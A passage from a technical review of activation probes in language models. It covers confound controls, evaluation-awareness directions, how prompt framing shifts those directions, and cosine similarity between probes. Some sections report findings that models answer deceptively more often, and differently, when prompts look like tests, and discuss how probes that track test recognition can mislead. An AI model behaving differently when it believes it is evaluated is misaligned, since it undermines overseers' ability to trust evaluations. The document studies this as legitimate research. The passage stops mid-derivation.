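| Concept | Words only | Probe carried to Qwen-3B | Probe carried to Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 0.981 | 0.932 | 0.669 |
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.952 | 0.926 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.966 | 0.972 |

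The probes have a clear advantage in AUROC only for sentiment, which depends on how words combine ("not bad" is praise). For jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training), the words alone predict the label better than either probe does.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* offers a fairer comparison, since its word-based classifier and its probes were trained on the same synthetic conversations and tested on the same unfamiliar datasets. The word-based classifier did clearly worse than the attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight. The classifier's vocabulary therefore can't account for the probe's success.

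*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) states the check as a rule: a probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the best classifier built from features of the prompt, such as its length, topic, keywords or the year it mentions. The paper's example is a probe for whether a model will answer correctly. If the hard questions all concern events after the model's training data end, the probe can succeed by detecting "2025". A probe that passes this test could still rely on other confounds, because word counts don't capture layout or word order, and a probe could detect both from the activations.

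### Scrambled-label controls

Another check measures how well a probe does when its labels are meaningless. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* because they worried that a flexible probe might learn a task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. In one task, their probes predicted a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

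A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could memorise much more. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights, so it also depends on how easily the activations identify each word.

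*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses a simpler version that shuffles the training labels and leaves the activations and test labels unchanged. This catches scores that come from the fitting procedure or from unequal class sizes, but it can't reveal a format confound. Shuffling breaks the label's link to both format and concept, so the control's score falls to chance whether the real probe relied on the format or the concept.

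Mehrafarin and Konstas avoid this by shuffling labels within each level of the suspected confound. In their data, success depended partly on an activation's position in the reasoning, so they shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. A probe that had only inferred the position would have done as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. Probes trained on the real labels had higher AUROCs than those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. The equivalent control for templates would be to shuffle labels within each template. If each template has only one label, shuffling changes nothing and selectivity is zero, which is the right result because the data cannot separate the concept from the template.

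Noël's control addresses a different problem. The published evaluation-awareness directions are differences of means from one set of prompts, scored on another, so there is little flexibility to worry about. The scoring method itself can make a meaningless direction look good. It takes

$$\max_\ell \left|\text{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5\right|,$$

the largest departure from chance at any layer $\ell$. A reversed ranking counts as success, and a model with 30 layers gives a direction 30 chances.

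To measure this effect, Noël took directions that another researcher, Manek, had published. They came from 204 questions, each in two versions with the answer letters swapped. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the activations of the two versions, the scrambled direction is

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i),$$

where each $s_i$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. Setting every $s_i$ to $+1$ gives the real direction. Noël repeated this 200 times for four models, with two ways of laying out the prompts because Manek's code contained both. The average scrambled score was between 70% and 116% of the published one, and it exceeded the published score in two of the eight cases. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was below the scrambled average under either layout (0.220 and 0.203). No model beat its scrambled average by two standard deviations under both layouts.

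Why would a meaningless direction score so well? Let $\delta$ be the difference between the class means in the scoring set, $\Sigma$ the covariance within a class and $D$ the number of dimensions. Along a random direction of length one, the expected squared gap between the classes is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/D$ and the expected variance is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/D$, where the trace $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all dimensions. Their ratio is

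$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

so the number of dimensions cancels. If the classes are far apart relative to the total variance, even a random direction will separate them to some extent. Noël's measurements of this ratio predict an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, once reversed rankings count as successes, and the observed value was 0.599. Taking the best layer raises it further.

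The published directions may still contain real information, and Noël doesn't claim otherwise. On a test this easy, an informative direction can score no better than a scrambled one. How well the control works also depends on how much the pairs vary. Random signs shrink the shared and individual parts of the pair differences by about the same factor, so the scrambled direction resembles the real one about as much as a single pair does. In Manek's data, a single pair has a cosine of only 0.14 with the full direction, so the scrambled directions are close to meaningless. In Noël's own data, where the same two framings surround every task, one task already gives a cosine of 0.99. Random signs would then mostly return the real direction or its reverse, and either would score well. Reversing exactly half of the pairs would avoid this.

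### Matched prompt pairs

Researchers can also try to remove the confound from the prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* builds its direction from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and differ only in whether the text signals real use ("You are talking to a real user:") or a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator:"). The paper argues that surface features are unlikely to dominate the direction because style, length and topic match within each pair. The researchers tested the direction on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Its AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, while random directions averaged about 0.5.

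Matching removes the confound that Devbunova found in the standard training data. Both prompts in a pair have the same layout and task, so the offsets from layout and task cancel and neither feature can predict the label. The prompts still differ in wording, and the difference between their activations includes everything that the wording changes. The phrase "AI evaluator" might activate a representation of evaluation, but it might equally activate representations of AI systems or formal settings. More pairs with similar wording would not separate these possibilities. This is why Noël's framing pairs could give different directions even though their tasks were identical.

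Matching the training prompts also doesn't control for differences between the test prompts. MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length, as the paper acknowledges, and a direction could separate them by tracking any of these. For one model, Nemotron3-49B, averaging activations over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers, so the ranking that held for GSM8K and TruthfulQA was reversed on MASK. A direction for evaluation should place all three benchmarks on the same side of WildChat, but a direction for some feature of the text need not. The random-direction control suggests that an arbitrary direction would not reach 0.7, but it doesn't rule out that a direction that tracks genre could.

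Donnelly and colleagues tested the same direction on individual prompts, using the section sign as the label, which is a more demanding test than separating a benchmark from a chat log. They computed ten probes on the original Qwen model, including one from the same 16 matched pairs, and tried to predict from the fine-tuned model's activations whether the sign would appear. None of the ten did so reliably, though fine-tuning may have changed the representations they relied on. Adding the 16-pair direction to the activations was still their most effective way of steering the model, so the direction does affect the model's behavior.

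### Rewriting benchmarks by probe score

A confounded probe does more damage when researchers use its scores to change the tests. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) wanted to make 371 role-playing prompts look less like tests. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven versions of each prompt, then chose the one that an evaluation-awareness probe on Llama 3.3 70B scored as most similar to real use. If no rewrite scored better than the original, they kept the original.

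The mean probe score rose by 30%, and the share of prompts above the threshold for real use rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. Across six models, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13 points. Xiong and colleagues attribute these changes to evaluation awareness.

Format could explain much of the rise in probe scores. The rewriter's instructions were to remove labels, bullets, headings and numbering and produce a single conversational paragraph. Choosing the best of seven rewrites then favours whatever the probe responds to. If this probe follows format as Devbunova's standard probe did, the procedure selects the rewrites that look least like a benchmark, and a model might still recognise the scenario in them as a test.

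The model's behaviour may also have changed because the rewriting altered the request itself. In the paper's example, the original prompt tells the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague, and asks for that character's next line. In the rewrite, a user competing with the colleague for a promotion asks the model how to damage her reputation. A model may agree to play a dishonest character but refuse to help with a real smear, whether or not it suspects a test. Xiong and colleagues checked all 371 rewrites by hand for preserved intent, but this example changes who is asking and what they want.

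The control, which randomly altered sentences, left the share of prompts above the threshold at 15.1%. This shows that not every edit raises the probe's scores, but it can't distinguish a change in format from a change in perceived context. A more informative control would compare how models respond to the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring rewrites of each prompt. Both come from the same rewriter under the same instructions, so if models answered them alike, the probe's scores would not explain the change in behaviour.

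## How framing changes the direction when the content is fixed

Rewriting a benchmark can change both a prompt's wording and its task, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Noël kept the task fixed by writing six framings that introduce it as a test and six that introduce it as ordinary use, then placing the same task text in all twelve. Each direction is the average activation under one test framing minus the average under one ordinary-use framing. Pairing each test framing with each ordinary-use framing gives 36 directions per model, all nominally for the same concept.

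Each framing is a short paragraph about the model's situation. The "oversight" framing describes a monitored trial in which supervisors watch the session live for departures from expected conduct and examine flagged sessions more closely. Two other framings describe ordinary use. In the "agent" framing, the model is partway through a job for a user who is waiting for the result, and each step feeds into the next. The other describes a private chat with someone going about their day. Both ordinary-use framings also state that nobody is grading the model, which real users seldom say.

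Noël measured the directions in ten models with 135 million to seven billion parameters: four from the Qwen2.5 family, three from SmolLM2, two from Llama 3.2 and one from Gemma 2.

### How far the directions move

Directions from the same pairing are almost identical (cosine 0.9995), while those from different pairings have an average cosine of only 0.3749. To see where the difference comes from, let $\mu_e$ be the average activation under test framing $e$ and $\mu_d$ the average under ordinary-use framing $d$. Then

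$$w_{ed} = \mu_e - \mu_d = c + a_e - b_d,$$

where $c$ is the average difference between the test framings and the ordinary-use framings, $a_e$ is whatever distinguishes framing $e$ from the other test framings, and $b_d$ does the same for ordinary use. The 36 directions are therefore combinations of only 12 averages, and two directions that share a framing also share half of their data.

Noël estimates that 27.3% of the variance in the directions is common to all pairings, 39.9% belongs to the test framing and 31.5% to the ordinary-use framing. These shares account for the average cosine. There are 630 ways to choose two of the 36 directions. In 90 of them the two share a test framing, in another 90 they share an ordinary-use framing, and

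$$0.273 + \tfrac{90}{630}(0.399) + \tfrac{90}{630}(0.315) = 0.375.$$

The same shares imply quite different cosines for the three kinds of comparison:

| What the two pairings share | Number of comparisons | Implied average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| The test framing | 90 | 0.67 |
| The ordinary-use framing | 90 | 0.59 |
| Neither | 450 | 0.27 |

Research groups that write their own prompts will usually share neither framing, so the last row is the relevant comparison for their probes. Its cosine of 0.27 corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees. Under the additive model, this means the framing-specific parts together are about 1.6 times as long as the common part, compared with 1.3 when calculated from the overall average.

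Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar gap for other concepts. They computed steering vectors for Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 datasets, each about one behaviour or attitude of an assistant. A steering vector here is a difference of means that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The seven prompt types differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or an answer already filled in. Vectors from the same samples but different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Within one prompt type, vectors from different random samples of 200 to 500 examples had cosines above 0.99.

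Part of that gap arises because Braun and colleagues read the activation at the answer when the prompt contained a filled-in one and at the end of the prompt otherwise. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 among the prompt types without a filled-in answer, so the directions differ even when the activations are read at the same position.

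The vectors nevertheless had similar effects. On average, all seven prompt types moved the model towards the intended behaviour, and if one type worked well on a dataset, the others usually did too. Agreement between types was much weaker on individual prompts. Two directions with a low cosine can therefore still have something useful in common.

### Opposite trends with model size

Two studies used evaluation-awareness directions to examine whether larger models are better at recognising tests, and they reached different results. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that their evaluation-awareness scores rise with size according to a power law. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek,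 2026) found no power law in 11 models. The best AUROC fell with size in Gemma 2, from 0.756 to 0.586, and rose and fell irregularly in Qwen 2.5.

The correlation between score and the logarithm of model size is +0.60 for Chaudhary and colleagues' models and about −0.55 for Manek's. Without the smallest Llama and the largest Gemma, the correlation for Manek's models would be only about −0.20.

Noël could get either sign from the same four Qwen2.5 models by changing the framings. He used the same best-layer score and the same 400 test prompts as the earlier studies. The table gives the correlation with the logarithm of model size for each pairing:

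| Test framing | Private chat | Code editor | Agent | Support | Advice | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.00 | −0.99 | −0.67 | +0.08 | −0.54 | +0.67 |
| Certification | −0.94 | −0.80 | +0.25 | −0.62 | −0.26 | −0.53 |
| Leaderboard | −0.17 | +0.41 | +0.68 | +0.50 | +0.89 | −0.03 |
| Oversight | −0.82 | +0.48 | +0.94 | +0.09 | +0.69 | −0.02 |
| Red team | −0.99 | −0.74 | +0.09 | +0.41 | +0.56 | +0.57 |
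| Rubric | −0.70 | +0.51 | +0.70 | +0.03 | +0.28 | +0.61 |

Every row contains both positive and negative values, so for any test framing, changing the ordinary-use framing can reverse the trend. Noël reports the same for every column, but the private-chat column has only one positive value, which is very slightly above zero.

The scores behind these correlations differ less than the correlations suggest. From the smallest model to the largest, the four scores are 0.170, 0.176, 0.189 and 0.217 with the oversight and agent framings, and 0.242, 0.187, 0.186 and 0.188 with oversight and private chat. The correlation of −0.82 for oversight and private chat depends entirely on the smallest model, since the other three score almost the same.

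Four points also produce extreme correlations easily. If the scores were normally distributed noise, unrelated to size, every correlation between −1 and +1 would be equally likely. A range from −0.99 to +0.94 over 36 pairings is therefore unremarkable in itself, as is the fact that both published correlations fall inside it. In a related calculation, Noël finds that if each pairing's trend were equally likely to go up or down, the probability that all six test framings show both signs would be 0.83.

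His better evidence is that the trends repeat. He split the 400 test prompts into random halves 20 times and estimated each pairing's slope separately on each half. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set of prompts. The slopes therefore don't come mainly from the choice of test prompts. But both halves used the same four models, so this doesn't show that a framing would produce the same trend in other models.

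Noël repeated the experiment on two more families. The trend again took both signs in each, although positive slopes were more common:

| Family | Model sizes | Range of correlations | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.99 to +0.94 | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.62 to +1.00 | 67% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.84 to +1.00 | 83% |

Noël attributes the disagreement between the two published studies to framing, but his evidence doesn't establish this. Although framing alone can produce either sign, both studies appear to have built their directions from the same set of about 200 prompt pairs. They also tested different models. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the Qwen family, whose scores did not rise with model size, because its training data reportedly contained benchmark questions.

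The chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's, may also have differed. Chaudhary and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B with three templates, and the default gave a substantially higher score than the other two.

The upward trend held when Noël subtracted an estimate of the gain from choosing the best layer, with the correlation falling only from 0.600 to 0.561. This was the only correction he could apply. He couldn't run his scrambled-label control, a stronger check, on the 15 models.

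Noël's reanalysis gave less support to Manek's main claim, that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones. The AUROC was nearly the same across many layers, and resampling the test prompts typically moved the best layer across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%. The shift may be real, but comparing a single best layer per model can't establish it.

### Why more test prompts don't help

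A framing that shifts every model's score equally doesn't affect comparisons between models, but one that shifts some scores more than others can change the ranking. With oversight and private chat, the smallest Qwen2.5 model scores higher than the largest (0.242 against 0.188), but with oversight and agent, it scores lower (0.170 against 0.217). More test prompts would measure both gaps more precisely, but they wouldn't show which model is more aware of being tested.

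Noël quantifies this with generalizability theory, a statistical method for measurements that depend on the choice of test conditions. Suppose a study averages each model's score over $k$ framings and $n$ blocks of test prompts. The reliability of the differences between models is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + V}, \qquad V = \frac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{res}^2}{kn}.$$

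Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance from differences between models that hold under every framing and on every block, and $V$ is the error variance. The interaction variance $\sigma_{mw}^2$ measures how much the differences between models change with the framing, and $\sigma_{mi}^2$ measures how much they change with the test prompts. The remaining variance is $\sigma_{res}^2$. A reliability of 1 means new framings and new test prompts would reproduce the same differences between models.

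For the four Qwen2.5 models, $\sigma_m^2$ is only 0.8% of the total variance, and $\sigma_{mw}^2$ is 13.4 times $\sigma_{mi}^2$. With one framing and one block of test prompts, the reliability is 0.018. Adding test prompts shrinks only the terms divided by $n$, so the reliability can't rise above 0.021 that way. Adding framings shrinks the much larger term $\sigma_{mw}^2/k$ and raises the limit to 0.541. If that limit assumes the four blocks in Noël's design, these figures are consistent with $\sigma_{mw}^2$ being about 46 times $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_{mi}^2$ being about 3.4 times $\sigma_m^2$.

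No number of framings would give these four models the reliability of 0.80 that researchers conventionally ask for. Noël's figure of about nine framings assumes instead that the models differ as much as their published scores suggest. That assumption is generous, because the published scores span 0.102, while the models' averages over all his framings span only 0.023. A span 4.4 times as wide implies roughly 20 times the variance between models. The requirement rises to 56 test framings when he estimates the effects of the test and ordinary-use framings separately. For OLMo-2, where the models differ more, he gets about ten from the measured variances alone.

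Noël says that current practice is to use a single framing pair. Extra prompt pairs help with this problem only if they vary the framing as well as the task.

These estimates are unstable. With four models, the estimate of $\sigma_m^2$ has only three degrees of freedom. When Noël computes single-framing reliability the same way for the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families, it ranges from 0.012 to 0.263. Comparisons between families are even less stable. His estimate for one framing was 0.00002 with seven models and 0.640 after he added the three SmolLM2 models. He rejects the higher figure because every SmolLM2 model is small, so the effect of family is confounded with the effect of size.

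Small choices in the code also affect the results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure, all consistent with the published descriptions. The versions differed in details such as whether to include tokens that contain only spaces. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the total variance, more than any other source. During the project, a change in how a file encoded line breaks reversed the sign of one of his main results.

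His paper is a single-author preprint, and he designed the framings himself instead of sampling them from other researchers' prompts. Other framings could have larger or smaller effects. The general pattern is better supported than any one estimate, because in all three families the framing changed the differences between models more than the choice of test prompts did.

### Asking the model to judge a statement

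Poulis and colleagues, unlike Noël, put the same framing around both classes, true and false statements. They trained logistic probes on the final token of plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and on the same statements inside instructions. They used one instruction to ask whether the statement is correct, another to ask whether it is "TRUE or FALSE", and two others to ask whether the model can evaluate it. In all four prompts, the instruction is on the line before the statement and "Answer:" comes after the statement.

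In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, directions from plain statements mostly had low cosine similarity to directions from statements with an instruction. The two directions were almost perpendicular for simple statements about cities, their negations, and pairs of such statements joined by "and". For arithmetic and for statements that require counting, they became more similar in the last layers. Directions from any two of the instructions had high cosine similarity, even though the instructions were worded differently.

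General instability does not easily explain this pattern. If the probes were sensitive to any change of wording, the directions for the four instructions should also have differed from one another. The low cosines alone are weaker evidence than Noël's, because logistic directions also depend on the variation within each class.

Poulis and colleagues then tested which part of the prompt mattered. Changing the final colon to a full stop made little difference. Their other controls varied the opening line and the word "Answer":

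| Opening line | Without "Answer" | With "Answer" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Not tested |
| "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." | Not tested | Low cosine with the baseline in most layers |
| "Is the following correct?" | Close to the baseline | Even lower cosine with the baseline |

The instruction has little effect on the direction unless "Answer" follows the statement. When it does, even a meaningless opening line changes the direction, though less than a request to judge the statement does. Testing "Answer" without any opening line would show how much of the change comes from that word alone.

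The directions may differ because the model predicts how the text will continue at the final token of a plain statement, but predicts a verdict after "Answer:", and the probe may pick up that verdict. The directions from different instructions could then agree because the instructions all ask for a verdict, or because they share the same layout. The controls with irrelevant opening lines also have that layout, so comparing their directions with those from the instructions would help distinguish these two explanations.

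The probes' performance on other tasks somewhat supports the first explanation. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic ranked simple factual statements with an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompts included an instruction to judge, but transferred only weakly without it. Controls with irrelevant opening lines behaved like plain statements, so the extra text and layout alone don't explain the improvement.

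### Surface traces and changed computation

Framing could change a direction by adding information about its wording to the activations, without changing how the model represents the concept, or by changing what the model computes about the content.

Noël's design can't separate a representation of being tested from a trace of the prompt's wording. Because the two classes have different framings, the direction contains the whole difference between the template offsets, including any trace of particular words. A single task is enough to recover almost the full direction for a given pairing, so the framing adds nearly the same vector whatever the task. Both explanations are consistent with this, since neither a trace of fixed wording nor a representation of being tested needs to depend on the task. Reading only the last token doesn't rule out a trace of wording, because attention can carry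 traces of the framing to that position.

Some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences in meaning. An audit by supervisors differs from a leaderboard, and an agent in the middle of a job differs from a partner in a private chat. Even a model that represented all these situations accurately would produce different directions depending on which ones were paired. The directions would then contain meaningful information, but they would not represent a single concept of evaluation that researchers could compare between models.

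The instruction experiment is more informative on this point because true and false statements have the same framing, so any trace of the framing that is the same for both cancels out of the difference between them. The change in direction must come from how the model represents the difference between true and false or from the variation around that difference. Together with the effect of "Answer", this suggests that the framing changes what the model computes at the final token, although Poulis and colleagues did not measure how the model uses these directions.

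Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in and trained a logistic probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. They then placed new questions after a short conversation in which the user declares "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model gives two reversed answers as examples.

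To measure the effect, they subtracted the probe's score for the non-factual answer to each question from its score for the factual answer, then summed the differences. The total became negative because non-factual answers now scored higher on the direction that had represented factual ones. A surface trace that shifted both scores equally would have left the total unchanged.

The probe may have learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is the factual answer in ordinary contexts but not in opposite-day ones. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions from both contexts, labelling the factual answers as factual in each. They tested it during two role-play conversations, one about the model's consciousness and one in which the model describes the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the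 same, but scores for questions related to the conversation reversed.

The change depends on the subject of the question, so a simple trace of the earlier text can't easily explain it. The new probe could still be following the answer that suits the role the model is playing, because training it on opposite day removes only one way for expected answers to differ from the facts. Either way, the context changed how the model represented the same question and answer. Adding the same direction to the activations could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

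## What cosine similarity between directions shows

The two probes in the worked example have a cosine similarity of 0.2. This is low, but it could still be strong evidence that they share a component, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine much closer to 0. To interpret the number, a researcher has to know what cosine to expect between two unrelated directions and between two separate estimates of the same direction.

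### The cosine of unrelated directions

If every direction in $D$ dimensions is equally likely, the cosine of two independent random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{D}$. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this baseline for text embeddings with 768 dimensions, where the standard deviation is 0.036 and almost all random pairs have a cosine within 0.108 of zero. In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.016, so a cosine of 0.2 is almost 13 standard deviations above zero.

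Directions computed from activations don't spread evenly over all dimensions, because the activations vary mostly along a few of them. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a quantum-computing paper, treats the general case, in which an effective dimension replaces $D$. For random directions with covariance $\Sigma$, the typical size of the cosine is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}.$$

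If the data vary equally along 100 dimensions and not at all along the others, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 100 and the standard deviation is 0.1. A cosine of 0.2 is then two standard deviations from zero, and about one in 20 random pairs would have a cosine at least that far from zero. Real activations can be this concentrated. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports an effective dimension below 100 in the main text and below 200 in an appendix, for data in a space of 8,192 dimensions.

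The right baseline also depends on how the researcher computes the direction. If the labels are random, a difference of means is sampling noise whose covariance is proportional to that of the activations, so the formula above applies. If the method also multiplies the difference by $\Sigma^{-1}$, the noise has a covariance proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ instead, and the dimensions with the least variance dominate. A safer approach is to estimate the baseline from the data by repeatedly shuffling the labels in both datasets, refitting both probes by the original method and recording the cosine. A cosine well above this baseline means that the labels have something in common in the two datasets, but that could still be a confound, such as positive examples being longer in both.

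### The cosine of a direction with itself

Sampling noise lowers the cosine even when two probes estimate the same direction. Write each estimate as the true direction plus noise, $\hat w = w + e$. If the noise in the two estimates is independent, it adds nothing to their inner product on average, but it makes both vectors longer. The observed cosine is therefore approximately

$$\cos(\hat w_A, \hat w_B) \approx \cos(w_A, w_B)\,\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2}.$$

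The reliability $r$ is the cosine one would expect between two independent estimates of the same direction. To measure it, researchers split a dataset in half and compare the directions from the two halves. Each half contains only half the prompts, so this cosine, $r_{1/2}$, understates the reliability of the full estimate. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

$$r = \frac{2\,r_{1/2}}{1 + r_{1/2}}.$$

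*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies the same reasoning to ordinary correlations, testing whether irrelevant text in a prompt disturbs different models on the same questions. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, two halves of one model's trials had an average correlation of 0.73, or 0.84 after the correction. Noise at that level can't explain the near-zero correlations between models.

For the difference of means, *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) derives the expected split-half cosine. With $n$ prompts per class, class means a distance $\lVert\delta\rVert$ apart and independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each dimension, it is

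$$r_{1/2} = \frac{1}{1 + 4D\sigma^2 / (n\lVert\delta\rVert^2)}.$$

The formula matched the paper's measured values to within 0.0008 at every depth of the model.

Noise can lower the cosine between two directions even when both probes are very accurate. With 500 prompts per class, 4,096 dimensions and class means five standard deviations apart, the split-half cosine is 0.43 and the reliability of the full estimate is 0.60. A probe trained on all the prompts would have an AUROC of about 0.997 on new ones. Two research groups that used the same template but different prompts could each report a nearly perfect probe, yet the cosine between their directions would be only 0.60. If they had used different templates and found a cosine of 0.2, correcting for noise would raise it to 0.33.

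Noise of this kind doesn't explain Noël's results, since his split-half cosines were almost exactly 1. It matters more for logistic probes, which were less stable in Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) describes how dividing by the reliabilities goes wrong when a reliability is near zero or when the two measurements share noise. If both reliabilities are 0.05, an observed cosine of 0.04 becomes 0.8 after correction, but if the researcher estimates them as 0.02, it becomes an impossible 2. Noise is shared when, for example, a researcher puts the same statements into both templates and the true ones happen to mention larger cities, which affects both directions and raises their cosine. Using different statements for each template avoids this.

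The correction also does not remove template dependence, nor should it. Both halves of a single-template dataset contain the same template-specific axis, so that axis is part of the signal measured by the split-half cosine.

A further check is to score held-out data along the difference between two directions, which tests whether they differ by more than noise. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares a direction for false negatives with one for false positives, and judges their cosine against split-half values instead of 1. It then scores new patients along half the difference between the two directions. If the directions differ only through noise, this vector should rank the patients no better than chance. The equivalent for templates is $v = \tfrac12(w_A - w_B)$, with both directions scaled to the same length. If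 the template-specific axes are real, $v$ will separate held-out true and false statements under both templates, in opposite orders.

### Cosine depends on the coordinates

The cosine can also change when only the units of the activations change. Take two probes with weights

$$w_1 = (1, 10), \qquad w_2 = (1, -10).$$

The probe directions $(1, 10)$ and $(1, -10)$ have a cosine of $(1 - 100)/101 = -0.98$, so they are nearly opposite. Their scores are $x_1 + 10x_2$ and $x_1 - 10x_2$. If the data have a standard deviation of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between them, the second term of each score has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The two probes therefore rank the prompts in almost the same order.

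Many researchers divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before they train a probe. In those units, the same two probes have weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and their cosine is +0.98. Every prompt gets the same score as before, because multiplying a coordinate by a factor divides its weight by that factor. But this rescaling changes the angle between the weight vectors. Rotating the space preserves all angles, so it doesn't change the cosine.

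The covariance-weighted cosine removes the dependence on units by weighting the inner product with the covariance of the test data, $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$, computed over both classes together:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w_B}}.$$

For a test activation $x$, the scores $w_A^\top x$ and $w_B^\top x$ have covariance $w_A^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w_B$, and each score has variance $w^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w$. The formula therefore gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For $w_1$ and $w_2$, this correlation is $(1 - 0.01)/(1 + 0.01) = +0.98$, regardless of the units.

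In the worked example, the weighted cosine is much higher than the plain cosine. On template B prompts, half of them true, the scores of probes A and B have variances of 0.56 and 6.56 and a covariance of 1.31. Their correlation is therefore 0.68. Probe A puts little of its weight on the differences between template B's true and false statements, but the noise is small enough that those differences still account for much of the variation in its scores.

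### Why the weighted cosine follows transfer

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared both measures with transfer between truthfulness datasets in Llama-3.3-70B. A linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in a probe's AUROC on another dataset ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including some with nearly perfect transfer. It predicted the order of the pairs better than their AUROC values, with a squared rank correlation of 0.75, but the weighted cosine reached 0.95.

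Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the comparison to other models and concepts:

| Model and datasets | $R^2$, weighted cosine | $R^2$, plain cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender classification | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
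| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

The first row uses the same model and layer as the earlier paper, which reported a plain cosine of 0.56. The comparison is much the same with either value.

The explanation depends on how far apart probe A places the test classes. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the class means in the test data and $\Sigma$ the covariance within a class. The gap between the classes' average scores, in standard deviations, is

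$$s = \frac{w_A^\top \delta}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}}.$$

If the scores in each class are normally distributed, the transfer AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let the reference probe be the best linear direction for the test data, $w_B = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and let $z$ be the gap that it achieves. With equal class sizes, $\Sigma_{\text{tot}} = \Sigma + \tfrac14\delta\delta^\top$. Substituting this into the weighted cosine gives

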